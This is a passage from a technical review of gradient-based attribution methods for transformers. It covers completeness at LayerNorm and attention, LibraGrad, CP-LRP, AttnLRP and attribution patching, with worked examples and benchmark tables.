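| Gradient at the final state | 0.360 | 0.420 |
| Averaged gradient | 0.364 | 0.433 |

The classifier weights did worst here and in three of the four other comparisons, which ranked whole frames or all patches together. The method processes the maps further before the test, so these comparisons reflect the directions of the scores more than their exact totals. The results suggest that restoring the full logit by ignoring the normalization can make an explanation worse.

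The argument covers only changes of scale. Removing a token's contribution usually also changes the direction of the state, and estimates from a gradient at the final state can be wrong when the change is large. In VideoMamba, the median block moved the state by 23.8% of its length, and the first block moved it by 97%. A near-zero total correctly gives the effect of stretching a token's vector, but it does not measure what the token contributed.

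### How large are the gaps in trained models?

*XAI for Transformers* compared the sum of the input-times-gradient scores with the output for a text classifier trained on film reviews and a graph transformer trained on handwritten digits. The sum tracked the output poorly in both models, and on the digits the two were almost anticorrelated. The negative totals described above could produce this pattern, but the paper does not test this explanation. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also found severe gaps between the sum and the output in a Mamba language model and a Mamba image classifier.

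*LibraGrad* measured completeness errors in seven vision transformers, using 100 ImageNet photographs and the logit of the predicted class. Integrated gradients used 50 steps and a zero baseline.

| Model | Input-times-gradient | Full gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 13.6 | 11.4 | 8.5 |
| EVA2-S | 8.9 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| BEiT2-L | 9.0 | 11.8 | 6.7 |
| FlexiViT-L | 7.1 | 19.8 | 4.0 |
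| SigLIP-L | 9.3 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| CLIP-H | 1.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 |
| DeiT3-H | 8.6 | 10.6 | 6.4 |
| Average | 8.3 | 11.0 | 6.2 |

Adding the biases increased the error in five of the seven models, so missing bias terms are not the main problem. In a ReLU network with explicit biases, the middle column would be zero.

A further experiment on EVA2-S indicates that ordinary gradients damage attributions most at LayerNorm. *LibraGrad* corrected the backward pass at every operation, using methods explained in the next section, then restored the ordinary gradient at one kind of operation at a time. This lowered the score on a deletion test by 30% for LayerNorm, 9% for attention, 7% for SwiGLU gates and 0.3% for the activation functions.

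Restoring it at both LayerNorm and attention lowered the score by only 15%, half as much as restoring it at LayerNorm alone. Errors at different operations can therefore partly offset one another, and correcting only one may make an attribution worse.

### Why integrated gradients miss the jump

Integrated gradients are complete for LayerNorm in theory, because LayerNorm is smooth when ε is above zero. In practice, a sum over a modest number of steps from a zero baseline can miss almost all of the change in the output.

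On the line from zero to an input with variance 1, the variance at the point αx is α². LayerNorm's result there is proportional to

α / √(α² + ε)

With ε = 0.000001, this rises to 0.71 by α = 0.001 and to 0.999 by α = 0.02. A sum with 50 steps first evaluates the gradient at α = 0.02, where the function is nearly flat. The table shows how much of the change the sum recovers when it evaluates the gradient at the end of each step.

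| Steps | Share of the change recovered |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.3% |
| 300 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 51% |
| 10,000 | 95% |

Evaluating the gradient at the start of each step causes the opposite error. The slope at the baseline is 1,000 times the whole change, so with 50 steps the first term alone is 20 times the whole change.

*LibraGrad* proves that for any fixed number of steps, the sum with gradients taken at the end of each step approaches zero as ε does, and concludes that the numerical failure is unavoidable. This is correct for a single LayerNorm with a zero baseline, but a LayerNorm inside a network may receive a nonzero input even when the image is zero. Vision transformers usually add a bias and a position vector to each patch before the first block. In the BERT equations from Suzuki and colleagues, the biases in attention generally give the next LayerNorm a nonzero input even if every token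 vector entering the block is zero. The 0.3% figure therefore does not apply to whole networks.

A few steps can be enough to approximate the integral accurately when the path stays away from zero. Trędowicz and colleagues integrated gradients through VideoMamba's final normalization, from the state before each block to the state after it. With 16 well-chosen points per block, the result matched a 64-point calculation to within 0.0000002, and the blocks' contributions summed almost exactly to the total change.

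Whole transformers are still hard to integrate. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the error is purely numerical for smooth functions, so more steps should reduce the average error of 6.2 in the vision transformers. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) found that Falcon, Llama and Mistral language models needed about 500 steps for the error to level off. Qwen converged more slowly, so the researchers used 1,000.

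More steps may not make the scores useful. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that integrated gradients from an all-zero baseline perform poorly for large language models, and suggests that the path passes through inputs unlike any in the training data. However, its implementation took only about 20 times as much computation as a single-gradient method, which suggests roughly 20 steps. Other language models needed 500, so numerical error may also have contributed.

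## Can changing the backward pass make the scores add up again?

Yes, if the backward pass treats certain values as constants and scales the gradient along certain paths, the input and bias terms of a standard transformer sum exactly to its output. The model's predictions stay the same. In most experiments, the change also improves the attributions considerably, mainly because of its effect at LayerNorm. But several changes restore completeness, and they divide the credit differently, so completeness cannot determine which to use.

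### Freezing the attention weights and the divisor

*XAI for Transformers* proposes a repair that needs only a few lines of code. The method puts a stop-gradient on every attention weight and on the divisor in every LayerNorm, then computes input-times-gradient as usual. A stop-gradient leaves a value unchanged in the forward pass and treats it as a constant in the backward pass.

Attention is a weighted sum of token vectors when its weights are fixed, and LayerNorm subtracts the mean and multiplies by a constant when its divisor is fixed. Both operations are then linear and have no bias (apart from LayerNorm's learned shift), so the total score of their inputs equals the total score of their outputs. The table applies the repair to two examples from the previous section.

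| Operation | Output | Ordinary scores | Ordinary total | Repaired scores | Repaired total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention over the tokens 2 and 1 | 1.73 | 1.86 and 0.27 | 2.12 | 1.46 and 0.27 | 1.73 |
| LayerNorm of (1, 3), second entry | 0.995 | −0.005 and 0.015 | 0.010 | −0.498 and 1.493 | 0.995 |

Freezing the divisor also restores the branch's missing contribution to the scores. The earlier block added twice the first normalized entry of (3, 4) to the first feature. Its output was 4.70, but the scores summed to 3. With the divisor frozen, the first feature scores 4.70 and the second scores 0.

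The modified gradient is the gradient of a different function, one that equals the model at the given input but keeps its attention weights and divisors fixed when the input changes. The scores are contributions to the output of this frozen model, and they no longer show how the real model would respond to a small change in the input.

Applying LRP's basic rule to the frozen layers gives the same scores. Later papers call the method CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. It takes no longer than ordinary input-times-gradient, because the stop-gradients remove part of the backward calculation.

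### Tests on text, images and graphs

*XAI for Transformers* tested the repair on seven text datasets, including film reviews, tweets and conversations, and on two graph datasets. The graph tasks were to predict whether a molecule inhibits an enzyme and to recognize handwritten digits from images converted into graphs of connected patches.

The main test starts with an empty input, adds the highest-scoring words or patches first, and measures the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, with a larger area being better.

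| Backward pass | Film reviews (SST-2) | Hateful tweets | Molecules | Digits | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.847 | 0.772 | 0.646 | 0.942 | 0.728 |
| Attention weights frozen | 0.855 | 0.797 | 0.645 | 0.942 | 0.737 |
| Divisor frozen | 0.907 | 0.829 | 0.702 | 0.947 | 0.777 |
| Both frozen | 0.908 | 0.838 | 0.707 | 0.948 | 0.783 |

Freezing both the attention weights and the divisor gave the best result on all nine collections, but freezing the divisor alone gave about 90% of the average gain. Freezing only the attention weights sometimes made the results worse. On a second set of film reviews, it lowered the score from 0.920 to 0.911. In a separate test that removes the lowest-scoring features first, it did worse than the ordinary gradient on three of the nine collections.

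The paper also used the repaired scores to look for gender bias in DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify film reviews. The scores of male and female names had similar distributions overall, but the names that pushed the prediction most strongly toward "positive" were mostly common Western male names, such as "lee" and "barry".

### Extending the repair to every operation

Freezing attention weights and divisors leaves two of the sources of error described in the previous section, smooth activation functions and gates. *LibraGrad* corrects these too and proves that the whole network is then FullGrad-complete, meaning that the input terms and the explicit bias terms sum to the output.

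The proof works one operation at a time, because sums and compositions preserve completeness. The derivatives of f₁ + f₂ are the sum of the derivatives of f₁ and f₂, so adding the two identities gives the identity for the sum. A residual connection around a complete branch is therefore complete.

In a composition, f₂ takes y = f₁(x) as its input. The identity for f₂ expresses the output as y times the derivative of f₂, plus the bias terms of f₂. The identity for f₁ expresses y as input terms plus bias terms. Substituting this sum for y multiplies each term by the derivative of f₂, as the chain rule does in the backward pass. For example, if y = 2x + 1 and the output is 3y − 4, then x = 3 gives an output of 17. The input contributes 18, the inner bias 3 and the outer bias −4, which also sum to 17.

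Products need a correction, because in the ordinary backward pass for y = f₁ · f₂ each path receives the full credit y, for a total of 2y. *LibraGrad* multiplies the gradient on one path by a and on the other by b. The total is then

a · y + b · y = y, whenever a + b = 1

This result requires both factors to be complete. If only one is, setting the other's weight to 0 restores completeness by giving the complete factor all the credit. A quotient is the numerator times the reciprocal of the denominator, so freezing the denominator restores completeness in the same way.

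These results lead to four rules:

| Operation | Change to the backward pass | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Freeze the weights. | Tokens 2 and 1, output 1.73 | 1.46 and 0.27 |
| GELU or SiLU | Treat the function as x times a gate, and freeze the gate. | SiLU(1) = 0.73 | 0.73 |
| SwiGLU | Halve the gradient on each of the two paths. | SiLU(1) · 1 = 0.73 | 0.37 and 0.37 |
| LayerNorm | Freeze the divisor. | (1, 3), second entry, output 0.995 | −0.498 and 1.493 |

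Freezing the gate inside SiLU replaces the derivative with the ratio of output to input, which Armenta described as an alternative for activation functions in general. For SiLU, this ratio is the sigmoid of the input, so it always lies between 0 and 1, whereas for an ordinary sigmoid it can become very large when the input is near zero.

Attention also multiplies weights by token vectors, but halving its two paths would not make it complete, because the softmax that produces the weights is not complete. In the example, the path through the token vectors carries 1.73 and the path through the weights carries 0.39. Half of each adds up to 1.06, well short of the output.

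None of these rules adds computing time. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, show how to halve a gradient with a stop-gradient alone. The software adds half the product, computed normally, to the other half, computed behind a stop-gradient. The sum equals the original product, but only half of the gradient is passed back.

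### The LibraGrad experiments

*LibraGrad* applied the corrected gradient to eight existing attribution methods and seven image transformers. The deletion test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and removed the highest-scoring patches first. A method does better on this test when the model's predictions degrade faster. The segmentation test compared the attribution maps with outlines of the objects in 5,000 photographs.

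The table gives averages over seven models, or six for GenAtt, which cannot run on one of them. FullGrad+ adds up the input-times-gradient maps at every layer and all the bias terms. AttCAT and GenAtt combine gradients with attention weights, and GradCAM+ is a version of Grad-CAM that combines several layers.

| Method | Deletion, ordinary gradient | Deletion, corrected | Segmentation, ordinary gradient | Segmentation, corrected |
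|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-times-gradient | 30.7 | 45.1 | 39.9 | 54.8 |
| FullGrad+ | 40.6 | 64.2 | 43.4 | 67.9 |
| AttCAT | 43.4 | 63.5 | 45.6 | 62.4 |
| GenAtt | 48.7 | 51.5 | 56.4 | 64.0 |
| GradCAM+ | 39.8 | 46.7 | 49.0 | 56.5 |
| Random scores | 25.4 | – | 38.3 | – |

With ordinary gradients, the methods designed for transformers beat FullGrad+ on both tests. With corrected gradients, FullGrad+ had the highest average on both, although AttCAT came within a point of it on the deletion test. *LibraGrad* concludes that transformers may not need specialized attribution methods once the gradient is correct. The correction also helped on MLP-Mixer, an image network without attention, so attention cannot be the only cause of the problem.

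FullGrad+ scores do not add up to the output, even with corrected gradients, because the method counts the same credit at every layer. In a network without biases, the scores would total the output multiplied by the number of layers. The best results in the table therefore support correcting the gradient, but they do not come from a complete attribution.

*LibraGrad* describes the improvement as universal, which its own results contradict. The correction raised 53 of the 54 deletion scores and 51 of the 54 segmentation scores. The exceptions on these tests, and one from a collection of medical X-rays, were:

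| Method | Model or data | Test | Ordinary gradient | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM+ | DeiT3-H | Segmentation | 60.3 | 46.7 |
| GradCAM+ | SigLIP-L | Segmentation | 44.3 | 41.7 |
| TokenTM, another attention hybrid | BEiT2-L | Segmentation | 56.0 | 54.2 |
| TokenTM | BEiT2-L | Deletion | 39.6 | 38.3 |
| Input-times-gradient | X-rays (ViT-B) | Deletion | 25.5 | 21.6 |

The largest fall was on DeiT3-H, where GradCAM+ got worse at finding the object but its deletion score rose from 44.5 to 48.7. That would happen if the model relied partly on patches outside the object, so the corrected map may not be a worse description of the model.

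### Why half a repair can be worse than less

*LibraGrad* also tested FullGrad+ with parts of the correction removed, on one model, EVA2-S. The table shows the scores for segmentation and for the deletion test, whose relative losses are in the previous section. As noted there, errors at different operations can partly offset one another.

| Version of FullGrad+ on EVA2-S | Deletion | Segmentation |
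|---|---|---|
| All repairs | 71.7 | 79.4 |
| No repair to the activation functions | 71.6 | 79.3 |
| No bias terms | 71.5 | 79.2 |
| No repair to the SwiGLU gates | 67.0 | 71.1 |
| No repair to attention | 65.2 | 72.2 |
| No repair to attention or LayerNorm | 61.2 | 66.2 |
| No repair to LayerNorm | 49.9 | 72.1 |
| No repairs | 48.0 | 51.5 |

If LayerNorm still has its ordinary gradient, repairing attention lowers the deletion score from 61.2 to 49.9.

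For example, suppose a network computes x²/x, which equals x. At x = 3, the output is 3. In the ordinary backward pass, the numerator contributes 6 and the denominator contributes −3, so the score is 3, which matches the output. Repairing only the square reduces the numerator's contribution to 3, and the score falls to 0. Freezing only the denominator removes its −3, and the score rises to 6. With both repairs, the score is 3 again.

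*LibraGrad* does not test whether this kind of cancellation explains the result on EVA2-S. The same half repair did help on segmentation, raising the score from 66.2 to 72.1. The tests in *XAI for Transformers* partly agree with the deletion result, since freezing only the attention weights brought small gains and occasional losses. It therefore makes sense to repair LayerNorm first when using these rules.

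Leaving out the biases worsened the result on each test by only 0.2 points, although FullGrad-completeness requires them. Most of the improvement must therefore come from how the repaired gradient ranks the patches, and very little from accounting for the remaining part of the output.

### AttnLRP gives the attention weights a share

Freezing the attention weights ignores how the model chose them, so the queries and keys that determine the weights get no credit. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that this makes the explanation less faithful and rules out studying the queries and keys themselves. They keep the frozen divisor in LayerNorm but treat attention differently, in three steps:

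1. The product of attention weights and token vectors splits its credit equally between them. In general, each factor in a product of N factors gets 1/N of the credit. This is also the Shapley value with a zero baseline.
2. The softmax passes credit from the weights back to the matching scores by the ordinary gradient, so it does not conserve credit. A bias term absorbs the rest.
3. Each matching score splits its credit equally between its query and its key.

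For the tokens 2 and 1, the output of 1.73 is split equally between the token vectors and the weights, about 0.87 each. Of the weights' share, 0.10 passes back through the softmax to the tokens and 0.77 goes to the softmax's bias. The tokens receive 0.83 and 0.13, a total of 0.96.

Achtibat and colleagues justify the bias by pointing out that when all N inputs to a softmax are zero, each output is still 1/N, a constant that depends on none of them. Earlier methods forced the softmax to conserve credit, either by spreading this constant over the inputs or by passing the credit straight through. Both approaches can give credit to a matching score of zero, and the next rule then divides by that zero. In one example, the resulting scores reached 10¹⁵, while those of AttnLRP and CP-LRP stayed between −4 and 4.

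Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods on an image transformer and several language models. The first three rows below give the area between two curves, one for removing the lowest-scoring features first and one for removing the highest-scoring features first. The last two rows give the share of questions for which the highest-scoring token was part of the correct answer in the text.

| Model and task | Input-times-gradient | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
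|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, ImageNet | 0.80 | 2.53 | 6.19 |
| LLaMa 2, film reviews | 0.12 | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| LLaMa 2, predicting the next word | 0.18 | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| Mixtral, question answering | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Flan-T5, question answering | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

AttnLRP outperformed the other methods in every comparison, but not always because of how it handles attention. On ViT-B, it used the gamma rule, which increases the influence of positive contributions, in the ordinary layers. Applying the same rule to CP-LRP raised its score from 2.53 to 6.06, almost equal to AttnLRP's. Achtibat and colleagues link the large gap on Mixtral to its gated feed-forward layers and to the softmax used to select among its subnetworks. On Flan-T5, which lacks this selection step, the gap was 3 percentage points.

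### Which treatment of attention works better?

Later comparisons disagree. Arras and colleagues used 29,000 sentences in which a language model has to choose between the singular and plural form of a verb. They attributed the difference between the two forms' logits to the input tokens and checked whether either of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the verb's subject.

| Model | Random scores | Input-times-gradient | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
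|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.080 | 0.292 | 0.688 | 0.775 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.277 | 0.262 | 0.738 | 0.705 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.241 | 0.365 | 0.690 | 0.884 |

AttnLRP and CP-LRP both did far better than input-times-gradient, which did no better than chance on GPT-2 small. AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP on BERT and Llama but worse on GPT-2. The two methods ranked the same way on larger versions of all three models. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference between model families. The test also assumes that the model relies on the grammatical subject.

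*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) correlates attribution scores with a reference taken from the model itself, the change in BERT's logit when each word is masked in turn. On short film reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, it was 0.26 for CP-LRP and 0.25 for AttnLRP. Masking a word also changes the attention weights, so the reference includes effects that CP-LRP ignores, yet CP-LRP matched it at least as well as AttnLRP did.

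You et al. then used AttnLRP in some layers and CP-LRP in others. Freezing the attention weights, as CP-LRP does, helped most in the middle and later layers, while AttnLRP's rule could be more useful in the early ones. They attribute this difference to AttnLRP's softmax rule, which uses the slope at the current matching scores. Removing a word can change those scores so much that the slope gives a poor estimate of the effect.

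When words were removed in order of score, AttnLRP did slightly better than CP-LRP on the short reviews (0.83 against 0.79), but CP-LRP did better on the long ones (6.75 against 6.36). Results on image transformers were also mixed. In *LibraGrad*'s deletion test, AttnLRP averaged 44.9 and input-times-gradient with all the *LibraGrad* repairs averaged 45.1, but each beat the other by more than 10 points on at least one model.

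The choice may matter less when an analysis does not use the totals. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies rules modeled on AttnLRP to forecasting transformers, averages the absolute scores over many inputs, and uses these averages in place of the average squared gradient. Taking absolute values discards the sum, so conservation has no role here. The substitution can fail if the inputs have different scales, because contributions and sensitivities can then rank them in opposite orders, as in the investment example in the first section.

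### Completeness leaves the split open

For x₁x₂ at (2, 3), the output is 6. The weights a = ½, b = ½ give scores of (3, 3), and the weights a = 1, b = 0 give (6, 0). The weights a = 2, b = −1 also satisfy the theorem, with scores of (12, −6). All three attributions are complete, so completeness is not evidence for any one of them.

When the two factors have the same role, the symmetry of the product suggests an equal split, and both the Shapley value and integrated gradients give (3, 3) from a zero baseline. *LibraGrad* departs from an equal split in attention because the softmax path is incomplete. That reason concerns whether the scores add up, not what the attention weights do.

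Suppose a question word directs attention to two words in a passage. Their values are 5 and 1, and their attention weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so the output is 4.6. If the backward pass treats these weights as constants, the passage words get scores of 4.5 and 0.1. The question word gets no credit from this attention head for directing attention, even though a different question could reverse the weights and reduce the output to 1.4. It may still get credit through its skip connection or in other layers.

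AttnLRP gives the question word some credit but loses part of the total to the softmax bias. A user who wants to know what information reached the output may prefer frozen attention weights, though these don't show why the model attended to some words more than others.

Freezing the LayerNorm divisor is also a choice, and it gives credit for changes in a vector's length, which the real LayerNorm cancels. In the previous section's VideoMamba comparison, ignoring the final normalization made the scores sum to the logit but slightly worsened the explanations. *LibraGrad* found a large benefit from freezing the divisors throughout a network. These findings are compatible because errors accumulate over many normalization layers, and the VideoMamba comparison changed only the last one.

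### Scores that depend on how a function is written

You et al. show that splitting a product's score equally between its factors violates implementation invariance. The product x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4) equals 24. If the network first multiplies x₁ by x₂, x₃ receives 12 and the pair receives 12, which is split again, so the scores are (6, 6, 12). If it first multiplies x₂ by x₃, the scores are (12, 6, 6). *LibraGrad*'s rule for SwiGLU would have the same problem in a chain of gates.

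They also tested this on a digit classifier with a simplified form of attention that has no softmax, so the order of the multiplications does not affect the output. AttnLRP scores for two versions with the same weights but different multiplication orders had a correlation of only 0.79. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both versions, but these scores had a correlation of −0.37 with the effect of removing each pixel, so implementation invariance did not make them accurate.

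The usual defense, that such scores may carry information about the architecture, is weak when two networks differ only in the order of a multiplication. Treating the whole product as one operation solves this example, because AttnLRP's general rule then assigns each factor a score of 8. You et al. suggest extending this idea to attention by writing rules for larger blocks, but do not develop them.

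*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) takes the opposite approach with DynamicLRP, which attaches rules to elementary operations such as addition and multiplication rather than to whole modules such as attention or LayerNorm. A small set of rules then covers any architecture built from those operations, so a new type of module needs no new rule. But with smaller operations, the order of calculation can affect the scores in more places.

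Suzuki and colleagues leave the gradient unchanged and apply integrated gradients separately to each attention module and feed-forward network. Scores from their method, LIG, are complete at every module boundary, up to numerical error. LIG doesn't use a and b, but it requires a baseline for each module. To compare baselines, they combined the attributions for the two modules in a layer and checked the result against an attribution for the whole layer. The agreement depended on the baselines, and one of the best choices was to start the feed-forward network's integration path where the attention module's path ended.

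## How are individual components and paths credited inside language models?

A component inside a language model can be credited with its direct effect or its total effect. The direct effect is what the component adds directly to the output, while the total effect also includes what later layers do with its result. Direct effects sum exactly to the logit if the final normalization is held fixed. Total effects don't sum this way, but they are closer to what happens when someone replaces or removes the component. Researchers often estimate total effects from gradients, and these estimates can be badly wrong for the components that matter most.

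### The residual stream as a running sum

The residual stream is the running sum that skip connections carry through a transformer. In a typical layer, each attention head reads the stream and adds a vector to it. The feed-forward network, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), then reads the updated stream and adds another. The sum for each token therefore has one term for each head and each MLP, plus the initial vector and any biases.

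The model normalizes this final vector and computes each logit as a weighted sum of its entries. If we treat the normalization's divisor s as a constant, both steps are linear and the logit splits into one term per component:

logit = w · x₀ / s + Σ w · o_c / s

Here x₀ is the initial vector, o_c is what component c adds, and w holds the weights for the token being scored, including the normalization's learned scale. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which is linear, and adds a constant.

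Suppose a token starts as (2, 1), a head adds (12, 4) and an MLP adds (−4, 5). The final vector is (10, 10), so RMSNorm divides it by 10. If w is (5, 0), the logit is 5, and the direct contributions are 1 from the initial vector, 6 from the head and −2 from the MLP.

This decomposition is complete even when the layers are nonlinear, because it credits each component with its final output, regardless of how the component computed it. It also gives full credit to vectors that mostly cancel each other. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared what different layers add to the stream, averaging over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the model tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The cosine similarity between neighboring layers' contributions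 averaged about −0.2 and fell as low as −0.4, whereas layers further apart were mostly unrelated or reinforced each other. A component may therefore be credited with a large direct contribution that the next layer partly cancels.

### Direct and total effects

Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit, and a later MLP takes the head's output as input and adds twice as much. The logit is 2 + 4 = 6.

| Component | Direct effect | Total effect |
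|---|---|---|
| Head | 2 | 6 |
| MLP | 4 | 4 |
| Sum | 6 | 10 |

The head's total effect of 6 includes the MLP's 4, because the MLP would add nothing without the head. Total effects therefore count that 4 twice, once for each component, so they add up to more than the logit.

An ordinary gradient measures the total effect. The derivative of the logit with respect to the head's result is 1 along the skip connection plus 2 through the MLP, for a total of 3. Multiplying this by the head's result, which is 2, gives a total effect of 6. A stop-gradient on the MLP removes the second path, leaving a derivative of 1 and a direct effect of 2.

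Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use stop-gradients in this way to trace credit between very small parts of a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split each weight matrix into subcomponents, each of which reads one direction of its input and writes one direction of its output. A subcomponent's activation a is the amount of its input that lies along the direction it reads. To credit a source subcomponent c′ for the activation of a later target c, they stop the gradient at every other subcomponent and calculate

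credit = (∂a_c/∂a_c′)* · a_c′ · g_c′

The asterisk marks the derivative with the stop-gradients in place. The factor g_c′ is the source's causal importance, which is near 0 if that subcomponent is unnecessary on this input. A source can directly affect a target many layers later, because the residual stream carries its output past everything in between.

Stop-gradients separate direct from indirect effects but do not guarantee completeness. As an earlier section showed, if a target receives the residual stream through RMSNorm, the ordinary gradient gives the target's sources scores that sum to almost zero unless the divisor is also frozen. Multiplying the scores by causal importance changes the total again.

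### Tracing a pronoun

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to the sentence "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The largest credit went to an attention subcomponent in the last layer, at the end of a path that carries information about gender from "princess" to the next word. Removing that subcomponent changed the model's top prediction to "his". The second-largest credit went to a path that starts from "lost" and raises the probability of pronouns in general.

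Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that still predicts "her". Six were enough, and with only those six active, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895. But this result depended on switching the others off completely. When the researchers partly restored the others in the most damaging combination they could find, the probability fell below 0.0005. A set of 150 subcomponents, chosen to withstand this treatment, kept it at 0.443. The six could therefore produce the word on their own, but they were far from a full account of the computation.

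A second case tests the credits more clearly. In "< u , v >", the model predicted the closing bracket with probability 0.547. Removing either of the two subcomponents with the most credit lowered this to 0.158 or 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The model then favored other closing symbols, so these two subcomponents seem to supply the type of bracket rather than the fact that one is open.

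The credits are still local because they describe the slope at one input. A saturated softmax, for example, can have a slope near zero even when it has a large influence.

### Attribution patching

Researchers use activation patching to measure a component's total effect directly. They run the model on two matched prompts, replace the component's activation in the first run with its activation from the second, let the later layers recompute, and record the change in the output. A common test is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should predict "Mary" after "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The contrasting prompt swaps the names. The measured output is usually the difference between the two names' logits.

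Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, which is impractical for a model with many thousands of neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

where a is the original activation, a′ is the replacement and M is the output. This is input-times-gradient applied to an inner activation, with the difference between two prompts in place of the input. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total.

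The estimate is exact only if M changes at a constant rate between a and a′. If M = a² and the patch changes a from 1 to 3, the true effect is 8. The slope at 1 is 2 and a changes by 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4.

### Where the errors come from

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured these errors in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, they averaged the absolute errors of the estimates and divided by the range of the true effects. The result was between 7% and 69% across 14 combinations of model and task.

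Most of the error comes from how later layers respond to the change, rather than from the patched component's own activation function. When Zhang and Wang used that function's curvature to correct the estimates, the error rose above 750%. The relevant curvature is that of the whole remaining network, which was between 2 and 66 times larger than the activation function's and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04).

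A second-order Taylor expansion captures the largest part of that response. It adds ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate, where δ = a′ − a and H is the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation. For a², this term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which brings the estimate to the correct 8. Software can calculate the term by differentiating the product of the gradient and δ, without building H. For one component, this takes about three times as much compute as one backward pass.

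If the change in activation is large, a single correction can overshoot. One can then split the patch into several smaller steps and recompute the gradient and correction at each. The table compares this method with integrated gradients along the same line from a to a′.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
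| Gemma-2-2B, comparing numbers | 7.4% | 0.6% | – | – |
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, recalling facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, recalling facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | – |

The correction works well on IOI in GPT-2 and Llama but removes little of the error on factual recall. This is puzzling because, by completeness, integrating the gradient from a to a′ gives the exact effect of the patch, so enough steps should remove any error due to curvature alone. Yet on the Pythia task, Zhang and Wang found diminishing returns beyond ten steps. Either the output changes too abruptly for these step counts, or something other than curvature makes the estimates differ from the reference measurements.

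Attribution patching covers every component in one backward pass, but the correction must run separately for each. Zhang and Wang therefore flag estimates for which the second-order term is large relative to the estimate. On GPT-2, correcting only the flagged heads gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every head, with 28% of the computation. One head known to detect repeated names had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th.

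### Learning the errors from a few exact measurements

The errors also follow patterns that a small sample can reveal. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the total error in one example. Many components' errors had the same sign within a prompt, and each component's error tended to recur across prompts for the same task.

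For a single prompt, one method patches a representative sample of components exactly and adds the median error of that sample to the estimate for every unmeasured component. It uses the rest of the budget to measure the components with the largest estimates exactly. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the whole budget on the largest estimates, at the same running time.

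The gain was greater for effects averaged over many prompts. On factual recall, corrections learned on earlier prompts cut the error of these averages by 75% to 79%, without any exact measurements on the new prompts. Using the earlier measurements themselves as the estimates gave errors 6 to 15 times larger. The gradient therefore provides useful information even where its raw estimates are poor.

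### Relevance patching

Another option is to change the backward pass. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the difference in activations but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, computed using the stop-gradients and halved products described in the previous section. It requires the same amount of computation as attribution patching.

They compared both methods with activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models. For the MLPs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects rose from 0.006 to 0.956. The improvement was also large for the residual stream but smaller for attention outputs. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so these figures show that the pattern of effects is right but don't show whether their sizes are.

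The deliberately altered gradient probably predicts a real intervention better than the true one because of the normalization. Suppose a patch changes a vector from (3, 4) to (−3, 4), which has the same length. RMSNorm's first entry falls by 1.70. The ordinary gradient predicts a fall of only 1.09, because it extrapolates the divisor's initial rate of decrease across the whole change. With the divisor frozen, the prediction is exact. Freezing helps whenever a patch changes a vector's direction much more than its length, which is plausible when the two prompts differ only in their names.

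Jafari and colleagues also used the method to find circuits, small sets of components that together produce a behavior. On subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, the circuits reproduced the model's performance about as well as those found using integrated gradients with ten steps, and finding them took much less computation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a later use that takes the gradient on the contrasting prompt, so that the scores estimate how much of the behavior would return if a component's original activation were restored.

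### Why an exact sum does not predict removal

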